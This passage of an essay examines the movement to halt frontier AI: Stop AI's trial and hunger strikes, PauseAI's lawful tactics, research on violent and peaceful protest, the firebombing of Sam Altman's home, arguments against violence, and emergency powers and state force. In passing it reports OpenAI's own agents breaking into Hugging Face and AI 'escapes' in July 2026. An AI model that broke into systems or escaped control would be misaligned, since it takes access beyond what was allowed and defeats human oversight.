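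Permission to argue necessity doesn't guarantee that the defense will succeed or even affect the verdict. Minnesota's courts allowed pipeline protesters to argue it, but in 2018 the judge acquitted them for lack of evidence before they could present it. That year a Boston judge accepted the necessity defense of 13 people who had obstructed a gas pipeline, after prosecutors had reduced the charges to civil infractions. The defense also succeeded in 1987, when a Massachusetts jury acquitted Abbie Hoffman, Amy Carter and other students and activists who had occupied a university building to protest CIA recruitment.

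### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI's members admitted blocking OpenAI's business and wanted a trial, where they hoped a jury would hear about the danger of extinction. In November 2025 someone from their defence team walked onto a stage in San Francisco during an event and served Sam Altman with a subpoena. Reichstadter said Altman would have to testify that he was knowingly endangering humanity.

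Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the eventual trial judge, and in December the court quashed the subpoena. Altman's testimony would probably have added little to the necessity defence. He had already said publicly that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us", and his agreement that a danger exists would not show that the defendants could avert it by using a padlock.

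After several delays, Kaufmyn became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, and Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last ten days if the judge allowed that defense. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her about the danger of AI.

It is unclear whether Judge Michael Begert let the jury decide on the necessity defence. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reports that jurors were not persuaded that the fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that he did. Russell's testimony also suggests this, but the judge in the 2016 oil-train case heard similar evidence and still withheld the defence from the jury. We therefore can't tell from the conviction whether the jurors weighed the risk of extinction and rejected it as an excuse.

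The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Mishaan, the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that in June 2026 he sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, or work them off with 128 hours of community service. She had faced up to a year in jail and had expected about 30 days.

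District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is a strong description of people sitting outside a closed office, though a chained door could endanger anyone inside during a fire. San Francisco juries don't always side with her. Mission Local (2026) reports that in her case against people who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge to protest over Palestine, 11 of 12 jurors voted to acquit on a charge of trespass to interfere with a business. The jury leaned 10 to 2 towards conviction for conspiracy, and the judge declared a mistrial on both counts.

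An acquittal would not have left Stop AI free to keep blocking AI offices, although one organiser had hoped it would. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, so the next blockade would have meant a new trial. The proceedings drew little publicity at first. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to attend the opening-day press conference after receiving the group's email. Kaufmyn's jail term, which began on 14 August, brought her interviews and coverage abroad.

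She was surprised that Russell's evidence had not swayed the jury and said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". Stop AI had begun to demonstrate outside City Hall because, she said, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor could have used that remark to argue that the blockade would not have averted the harm by itself.

### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco in September 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten human existence and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

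He had staged similar protests before. UnHerd (2026) reports that in April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a Miami-Dade County mayor's office, and two months later spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a similar protest outside Google DeepMind's London offices in the same month. They asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet stopped after a little over two weeks. DeepMind did not make the promise during the strike. Their demand was far smaller than Reichstadter's, since DeepMind would have to act only if its rivals agreed to do the same. Such a conditional promise offers the assurance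 that each player in a stag hunt needs from the others.

A hunger strike in a public place usually breaks no law, so it isn't civil disobedience. The protester bears almost all the physical harm, which is good evidence of sincerity. But the strike can put unfair pressure on its target, who may feel responsible for a death after refusing an unreasonable demand. An executive who gave in would also encourage more hunger strikes, perhaps by someone who wanted AI development to go faster. The London demand avoids much of this problem because Hassabis could have met it with a one-sentence statement, and the public could have judged whether his refusal was reasonable.

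### Why PauseAI keeps to the law

Kirchner and Reichstadter both took part in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, told Fortune (2026), "I kicked them out." She said they had wanted to break the law, which PauseAI won't do. PauseAI's protest at OpenAI in February 2024, held jointly with a group called No AGI, was typical. PauseAI published the address in advance and scheduled the demonstration to last 90 minutes.

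The groups also differ in that PauseAI wants a halt that would end once its conditions were met, while Stop AI wants a permanent ban. A group seeking a conditional rule has to persuade officials to write the conditions, and it needs legislators willing to associate with it publicly. A criminal record can make that harder. A foreign student with a record can also lose a visa, and a teacher can lose a job, so a movement that expects its members to be arrested will lose some of the ordinary people it needs.

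Stop AI breaks the law mostly because it believes the danger is urgent. Reichstadter compares AI development to being pushed towards a cliff whose edge nobody can see, and believes civil resistance is the fastest way to get radical change. If extinction might come within three years, protecting a visa or a good relationship with a congressional office seems a poor reason to hold back, but this argument depends on the forecast being sound.

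Accepting civil disobedience can also make it harder for a group to maintain discipline. Stop AI calls itself a non-violent organisation, and its organisers have refused to work with anyone who plans otherwise. In November 2025, however, it said publicly that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might obtain a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Kirchner said he was no longer part of the group. His alleged conduct doesn't discredit everyone who blocks a door in protest. But PauseAI's rule is simpler to apply, because its volunteers only need to know whether something is legal. Members of a group that accepts some lawbreaking have to agree on which laws they may break, and keep agreeing when they are frightened and believe there is little time left.

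## What disruptive and violent protest achieves, and the case against violence

Members of Stop AI padlocked a door, hurt nobody and stopped very little work. A protest like that can help halt frontier AI development only if it changes what voters, legislators or companies do. Social scientists have measured such changes in other movements, and their results favour peaceful protest over violence, though less decisively than campaigners often claim.

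### Peaceful and violent campaigns

The best-known comparison of violent and non-violent campaigns is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Of the mainly non-violent campaigns, 53 per cent achieved their aims, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap mostly to size. The average non-violent campaign had more than 200,000 participants, about four times as many as the average violent one, because far more people will join a strike than a guerrilla army. Large peaceful crowds also make soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

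Both non-violent and violent campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of the non-violent ones and about 8 per cent of the violent ones had succeeded since 2010.

These figures can't prove that violence caused the failures, because movements may take up arms when peaceful protest already looks hopeless. Many campaigns counted as non-violent also included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that political liberalisation was more likely after riots.

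Campaigners against AI also want to change one policy rather than install a new government or create a new state. They are asking elected politicians to make that change and then persuade other countries to do the same. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 is closer to their situation. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Newspapers wrote about civil rights when police or mobs attacked peaceful marchers, but about crime and order when protesters started the violence.

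Wasow used rainfall to estimate how violence affected votes. Riots broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, but in some places rain kept people indoors. There is no obvious way for rain in April to change votes in November except through the riots, so comparing wet and dry places is a little like running an experiment. Wasow estimates that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans. The size of the shift is very uncertain, but it was probably enough to decide a close presidential election.

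Violence doesn't always cause a backlash. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared local votes before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that support for spending on public schools rose. But the rioters lived among the voters, who could see the poverty and police violence for themselves. Riots broke out in Barcelona in May 2016, halfway through a survey. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that support for the 15-M protest movement was 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riots than among those interviewed before. Support hardly fell among the movement's core supporters.

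Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers choose who reads about which protest. Orazani and colleagues combined such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. Reading about non-violent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by *d* = 0.25, a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile. The effect of violent protest was not statistically significant (*d* = −0.04, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), so violence might lower support somewhat, raise it a little or make no difference. The experiments support choosing peaceful protest, but they don't establish that violence backfires.

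These studies also measure how people feel just after reading an article, which is weak evidence of how Congress would vote. Critics add that a violent group may get its way by frightening people, whatever those people think of it. They also allege publication bias, arguing that few academics want to write a paper concluding that violence works and few journals would welcome one. If they are right, the published results understate how effective violence is, but nobody has shown by how much.

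### The radical flank effect

In six experiments with 3,399 participants, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that people who read about extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, felt less in common with the protesters and supported their movement less. A movement's extreme members can also change how people see its moderate ones, which researchers call a radical flank effect. In two experiments with 2,772 participants, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that when one faction used radical tactics, support for a moderate faction of the same movement increased because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

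Supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days in November 2022, which provided a test outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protest. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to feel closer to Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The gain is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protest. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to issue no new oil and gas licences, as Just Stop Oil had demanded, but Labour had many other reasons to do so.

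Armed groups seem to hurt non-violent campaigns for the same cause indirectly. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 non-violent campaigns, some of which had an armed group fighting alongside them. The armed groups had no clear direct effect on whether the campaigns won, but campaigns alongside them drew fewer people, and small campaigns were less likely to win.

No published study seems to have measured how protests about AI affect opinion or policy. Evidence from other movements suggests that Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look moderate to a nervous senator, but only if the senator can tell the two groups apart. They have similar names and share some former members. More sympathy would also help this cause less than most, because polls show that most Americans already want AI to develop more slowly. Campaigners lack votes in Congress and an agreement with China, and neither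 the experiments nor the surveys measured anything like those.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman, and that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill anyone inside. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors.

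These are allegations. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that carry between 19 years and life in prison. He also faces federal charges. The eight state charges include two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News. The judge who refused him bail accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but said, "I have to protect the public." His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

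PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Stop AI says he joined its online forum months before the attack, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

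The attack achieved nothing its author could have wanted. OpenAI paused some training that August, but only after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch, who was arriving in Washington to meet members of Congress, had to spend part of the week answering questions about the firebombing. The attack did no obvious lasting damage to public opinion, since most Americans still thought in September that AI was developing too fast. We can infer little from one attack about what a series of them would do.

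There was other violence that month. Days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. OpenAI said that shots near Altman's home two days after the firebombing had nothing to do with him.

### Why an attack would be wrong and would not stop AI

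The plainest objection is that violence wrongs the people it hurts. Someone who attacks a house can't know who is asleep in it, and a fire can reach neighbours and firefighters who have nothing to do with AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, calls such attacks immoral in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and says they would still be immoral if they worked. He holds this view even though he thinks AI may well kill everyone.

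Self-defence does not justify attacking people who work at AI companies, even if one believes that the companies threaten everyone's lives. It permits force only when force is needed to stop a threat and can succeed. Killing an AI executive, unlike shooting a gunman to save his hostage, would leave the company, its models and its competitors in place, so it would be revenge or intimidation. Self-defence also cannot justify harming office cleaners or security guards, who threaten nobody.

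*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) develops the argument about competitors most fully. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI and has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. He argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it could no longer use. No single researcher is essential either, he adds, because someone else would make a different advance a few months later.

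The argument also applies to attacks on property. Andreas Malm, in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), defends destroying property to fight climate change and thinks that earlier movements, such as the British campaign for women's votes, owed more to such acts than pacifists admit. Historians still disagree about whether arson helped the suffragettes, whose leaders suspended it in 1914, four years before Parliament gave some women the vote. Even if Malm is right about climate change, his case applies poorly to AI. Stopping one coal plant from opening keeps a little carbon out of the air, so each success helps. Yudkowsky points out that cutting AI research by 5 per cent would not save 5 per cent of humanity, but would only slightly postpone the same result.

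He may be too quick to dismiss delay. By Carlsmith's calculation, a year's delay would be worth a good deal if it allowed better safety research. But an attack on one company would delay the field by weeks or a few months at most, because Chinese developers are perhaps six months behind the leader and other American companies are closer still. The remaining companies might also spend less time on safety if they thought the attack had put them in the lead.

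Violence would also give governments a reason to restrict peaceful campaigning. In 1994, a year after an opponent of abortion murdered a doctor in Florida, Congress passed a law protecting access to clinics. The law punishes force and threats, but it also makes peacefully blocking a clinic door a federal crime. A similar law for AI companies would mainly affect groups like Stop AI. In the Altman case, the United States attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy. Governments and companies might respond to a series of attacks by moving AI work behind military security. Journalists and whistleblowers would then learn less about escapes like those of July 2026.

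Violence would also undermine an international halt. MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to declare where their chips are, and they will be much less willing to do so if private attackers might use the addresses. If saboteurs damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent them, and it might guess wrong if tensions were high. The rival governments would need to trust each other's promises, and neither can make promises for attackers it doesn't control.

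Yudkowsky admits that his own proposal relies on force, since police would eventually arrest anyone who defied a ban, and he thinks states should be ready to enforce a treaty militarily. But he argues that people can learn what a law forbids, predict what will happen if they break it, and avoid the force by complying. They cannot do this when a stranger decides by private rules which engineers deserve to die. One reader replied that states can be capricious too, and that Parliament was right to fight King Charles I when he broke the rules he was supposed to uphold. This is a fair objection to treating every government's force as legitimate, but it gives no authority to a lone attacker, who follows no public rules and is not accountable to any parliament.

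### Does belief in extinction imply violence?

Some opponents of the campaign accept that private violence is wrong but argue that its absence shows campaigners are insincere. They say people who really thought AI would kill their children would attack the companies. Mowshowitz collects examples of this argument from social media, including messages that dare campaigners to either bomb a data centre or admit that they are cowards.

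A bigger danger doesn't make an attack more useful, though the argument for violence assumes it does. "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones," Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a parent whose child has cancer. However certain the diagnosis, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". A reader objected that this comparison misses how an attacker thinks, because a puppy has nothing to do with cancer, whereas an AI executive has some influence on AI. The reader is right about how an attacker thinks, although the attack still wouldn't work. Campaigners who want to dissuade a potential attacker should therefore explain why companies and executives are replaceable.

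People who feared nuclear war after 1945 behaved as Yudkowsky recommends. They campaigned for treaties rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, since other mines would have supplied the uranium for bombs. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many had expected.

A belief can also be true even if it drives some people to violence. If an angry neighbour broke a factory's windows, that would not be evidence that its chemicals were harmless. Whether superintelligence would be dangerous depends on what it could do and whether anyone could control it.

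Yudkowsky also argues from the taunts that violence must be bad for the campaign, because opponents who dare campaigners to attack must expect to benefit. This is good advice for an angry young man who is being taunted, but it is weak evidence that violence hurts the campaign. Taunts only show what the taunters believe, and some taunters are probably just being unpleasant.

### Who is responsible for frightening people?

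A more serious charge is that warnings about extinction will push some listeners to violence even if every speaker condemns it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" looking for a purpose. She pointed to an earlier warning sign in November 2025, when OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at its offices.

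Nobody knows what the warnings contributed in Moreno-Gama's case. They may have shaped his thinking, or he may have sought them out because he was already ill and frightened. Still, Weiss-Blatt's general point is hard to dismiss. In the October 2026 poll, a third of Americans, equivalent to nearly 90 million adults, saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. If one in ten million of them turned violent, there would be about nine attackers. No movement can bring that number to zero, but language that doubled the rate would add nine more.

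The warnings also came from the heads of AI companies. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. After the attack on his home, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, finds the request hollow from someone who spent a decade raising the alarm. Altman is still a victim, but a rule against describing AI as a threat to humanity would have silenced the people building it as well as their critics.

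Since 1969 the US Supreme Court has protected even speech that advocates lawbreaking, unless the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A forecast of human extinction falls far short of that exception. Moral responsibility can go further than the law, as a reader told Mowshowitz, since we blame drunk drivers for deaths they never intended. But drunk driving benefits nobody, while a public warning, if true, may be the only way to get a law passed in time. If campaigners had to stay silent whenever a disturbed person might respond with violence, any such person could end a public debate.

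Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they believe it. He doesn't object to plain statements about cause and effect, such as an estimate of the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The distinction seems sound, because a listener can respond to a forecast by supporting a law, whereas someone told that a named man is murdering children may think of stopping him. Krueger's remark about companies putting a gun to everyone's head is borderline by that standard, because it describes a risk but also invites the self-defence argument.

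Those who want the warnings toned down have obligations too. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. He recommends engaging with the peaceful groups because ignored grievances can feed resentment. He notes that English textile workers began breaking machines after nobody listened to their complaints.

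### If the law refuses to act

The hardest objection to the case against violence comes from people who accept most of it. Congress might reject a halt, or the president might veto it, while China carries on and companies keep training stronger models until it is too late. If the danger is real, law-abiding people will then die with everyone else, and obeying the rule against violence seems to mean waiting to die. The companies' own conduct strengthens this objection. Altman says that society must work within the democratic process, but Platformer reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, and lobbied to weaken Europe's AI Act.

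While politics still has some chance of halting frontier AI development, an attack that angers voters can discredit the cause and lower that chance. If the chance fell to zero, this argument against violence would be much weaker. People who oppose violence only because it is bad publicity could therefore easily change their minds if they lost hope in politics.

The other reasons against violence would still hold if politics failed. An attacker who couldn't stop AI development worldwide while Congress was debating a bill couldn't stop it after Congress had rejected the bill. Politics would most likely have failed because AI's backers were strong, so the attempt would probably be even more hopeless. Investors, armed forces and at least two governments would want the work to continue, and they could afford to rebuild whatever an attacker destroyed.

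Readers of Yudkowsky's essay point out that violent revolutions have succeeded, in America in the 1770s and in Russia in 1917. Those rebels needed to win control of only one territory, where they could then make the laws. Rebels who won control of the United States would still have to stop frontier AI development in data centres abroad. The strongest moral cases for rebellion have also involved people with no vote, whereas American supporters of a halt can vote, campaign and stand for office.

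A failure of politics wouldn't make violence permissible either. It might satisfy the last-resort condition, but an attack would still have almost no chance of stopping AI and would endanger people who threaten nobody.

Moral and strategic reasons would fully conflict only if an attack would kill a few innocent people and reliably prevent extinction, and nobody has found such a case. A purely strategic thinker would have to support that attack, while Mowshowitz would still refuse. Yudkowsky gave a third answer in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that people so easily persuade themselves that harming others serves the greater good that anyone who reaches this conclusion should suspect their own reasoning before acting on it. His argument turns a strategic worry about mistakes into something close to a moral rule, and it applies most strongly to someone who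 is frightened, isolated and sure that time has run out.

People would still have nonviolent options after a defeat in Congress. Researchers could refuse to work on stronger models or reveal what their employers were hiding. Campaigners could press other governments, prepare a bill to introduce within a week of the next accident, block a doorway and accept arrest, or try to elect a different Congress. All of these might fail too. Valerie Sizemore, who helps lead Stop AI, told Goldman that peaceful organising had become more important since the attack on Altman's home, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

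## Emergency powers and the use of force by states

Unlike private attackers, governments have both the authority and the force to stop AI development. If Congress never passed a halt, a president could try to impose one under existing emergency laws, or attack an AI project abroad.

### What declaring an emergency would do

On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and that Congress had to act immediately. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he suggested recent disruptions to air travel and banking might be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns", and promised to reintroduce his bill in January. The disruptions he mentioned were apparently the November outages, which had ordinary causes. The passages quoted in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* address Congress,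 although the article presents the speech as an appeal to Trump. One passage includes "Mr. President", which is how senators address the chamber's presiding officer.

The speech had no legal effect. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency and names the laws he intends to use. The declaration lets him use emergency powers in more than a hundred other statutes but creates no new ones. Congress could also declare an emergency by passing a law, which Trump could veto.

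An emergency declaration by a president who opposes restraint would probably speed up AI development. Trump declared an emergency over energy supplies on his first day back in office in January 2025. In April 2026 he invoked the Defense Production Act to expand energy infrastructure, including data centres, according to Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026). If he declared an AI emergency, he might well define it as the danger of losing to China and respond with more power stations and chips.

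### Powers over industry and trade

A president can use the main powers of the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. He only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The statutory definition of national defense, which the Mercatus Center quotes, also covers energy, homeland security and space.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains the act's two most important powers. The government can require suppliers to fill its orders first, which it does regularly. It can also make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but have barely used it since.

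A president who wanted a halt could try to use the Defense Production Act to allocate AI chips to other work, leaving too few for a large training run. But the act allows control of a civilian market only for scarce materials that national defence needs and cannot get otherwise. The president would have to argue that the armed forces needed the chips, when the real reason was that training with them was dangerous. Courts also want clear authority from Congress before a president takes a step this large.

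The act's provision on voluntary agreements suits a pause better, because it gives competitors who cooperate under government supervision a defence against antitrust claims. Trump invoked it in June 2026 to increase weapons production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A president could use it to protect AI companies that wanted to pause development together, but would have to show a threat to national defence. Any company could still leave the agreement.

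So far the administration has used or threatened to use the act to get more from companies. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, says in Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that nobody had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Lawfare reports that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

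The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only when the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block many foreign transactions, which would let him cut off foreign investors or stop chip sales to foreign buyers. The act would be much harder to use against an American company that trains a model in Texas on chips it already owns.

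In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which made such a broad reading of it less likely to succeed. The majority described the act's powers as tools for sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts both acts among the more promising existing sources of authority over AI, but concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

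### Taking control of the companies

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later because Congress had not given him that power. In 1953 Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire. A president who wanted to take over AI companies today would therefore probably need a new law, and the government would have to pay their shareholders. If Congress could pass such a law, it could also pass one halting frontier AI development, at much lower cost.

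Sanders has proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies, with voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. That might let the government block a training run that needed the board's approval. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that Trump also likes the idea of public stakes, but mainly as a way to share the profits. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies outright and will instead gain influence gradually through stakes, subsidies and export controls.

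Supporters of nationalisation, such as the journalist Spencer Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), object to leaving something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction to oligarchs. But a government that owned the AI companies might still choose to continue development. The government's $10 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth about $50 billion by June 2026, Dolan reports, and a government with similar gains from AI companies would lose money by halting them. Sam Altman has said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, but such a project would not halt development.

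| Power | Legal trigger | Who can stop it | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declaration | The president's decision | Congress, if it can override a veto | None by itself |
| Defense Production Act | The president links an order to national defence | Courts, or Congress by letting the act lapse | Usually faster, but could protect an agreed pause |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Courts, or Congress with a veto-proof majority | Less foreign money and trade, little direct effect at home |
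| Taking over companies | A new law, with compensation | Congress, the president or courts | Depends on who governs |

### Two proposals for force between states

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wrote that the signatories should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, even in a country that had not signed and even at "some risk of nuclear exchange". He later explained that he meant the signatories should not be deterred by threats of nuclear retaliation, not that they should launch a nuclear first strike. He said they should announce this position well in advance, so that nobody started a war by misjudging what they would do.

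Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for a treaty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that leaders who understood the danger would join to save their own lives. A leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might gamble, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are far worse. They add that even a leader who disagreed would hesitate to defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia, and that if one did so anyway, members might have to use military force.

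Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate it or lose control of a superintelligence. This deterrent doesn't rely on a treaty. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. To make it more stable, they want states to clarify which acts would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities and give each other some view of their projects.

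Their scheme would let states keep training more capable models as long as nobody seemed about to gain a decisive lead. It would therefore not halt frontier AI development, whereas Yudkowsky wants to stop everyone.

### Whether such attacks could be justified

Ethicists usually ask whether those using force have legitimate authority, have tried less harmful means first, would keep the harm proportionate to the danger, and have a reasonable chance of success.

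The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A training run is not an armed attack, and the United States and China could each veto approval. States joining a treaty could consent to enforcement against themselves, but not against a country that stayed out. Yudkowsky admits that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. His precedent is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned. Deterrence has even less authority, because each state would be judging its own rival.

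The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered short strikes without a congressional vote. A president might therefore find it easier to bomb a data centre abroad than to close one in the United States.

A treaty can meet the last-resort condition more easily than mutual sabotage can, since its members can try inspections and sanctions first. Under mutual sabotage, a state has a reason to strike early, when its evidence is weakest, because waiting too long may let its rival succeed.

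Whether a strike is proportionate depends almost entirely on how dangerous the project is. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. If striking a nuclear-armed state carried a 2 per cent chance of a war on that scale, the expected toll would be 100 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, the strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points to offset those deaths. That risk would be acceptable to someone who thinks the data centre has an even chance of killing everyone, but reckless to someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand.

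An attack might also fail to stop the project for long. A small state might struggle to rebuild, but China could do it. Some historians think Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to expand a secret nuclear weapons programme.

The book's website cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a more recent precedent. Less than a year later the two countries were at war. An April 2026 analysis reported by CBS News found that the United States might have used more than half its stocks of four critical munitions. The 2025 strike is a poor example of force that stayed limited, although it may not have caused the war.

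Governments could also attack the wrong target. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 large data centres, two of which hide forbidden projects. If it detects 90 per cent of forbidden projects and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of lawful sites, it would flag an average of 1.8 forbidden projects and 4.9 lawful sites. If the government attacked every flagged site, nearly three in four attacks would hit a lawful one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Hendrycks and co-authors hope that transparency would reduce such errors, but rivals who expect sabotage have good reason to hide their projects.

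Their main reply on escalation is that the threat exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, so states would do better to manage it. This is a fair argument for hotlines and clear warnings, but a weaker one for announcing sabotage as a strategy, which could lead each side to prepare for it and to suspect it whenever a data centre failed. Yudkowsky replies that clear threats matter even if the allies are wrong about AI, because a rival who wrongly expects them to back down is more likely to start a war.

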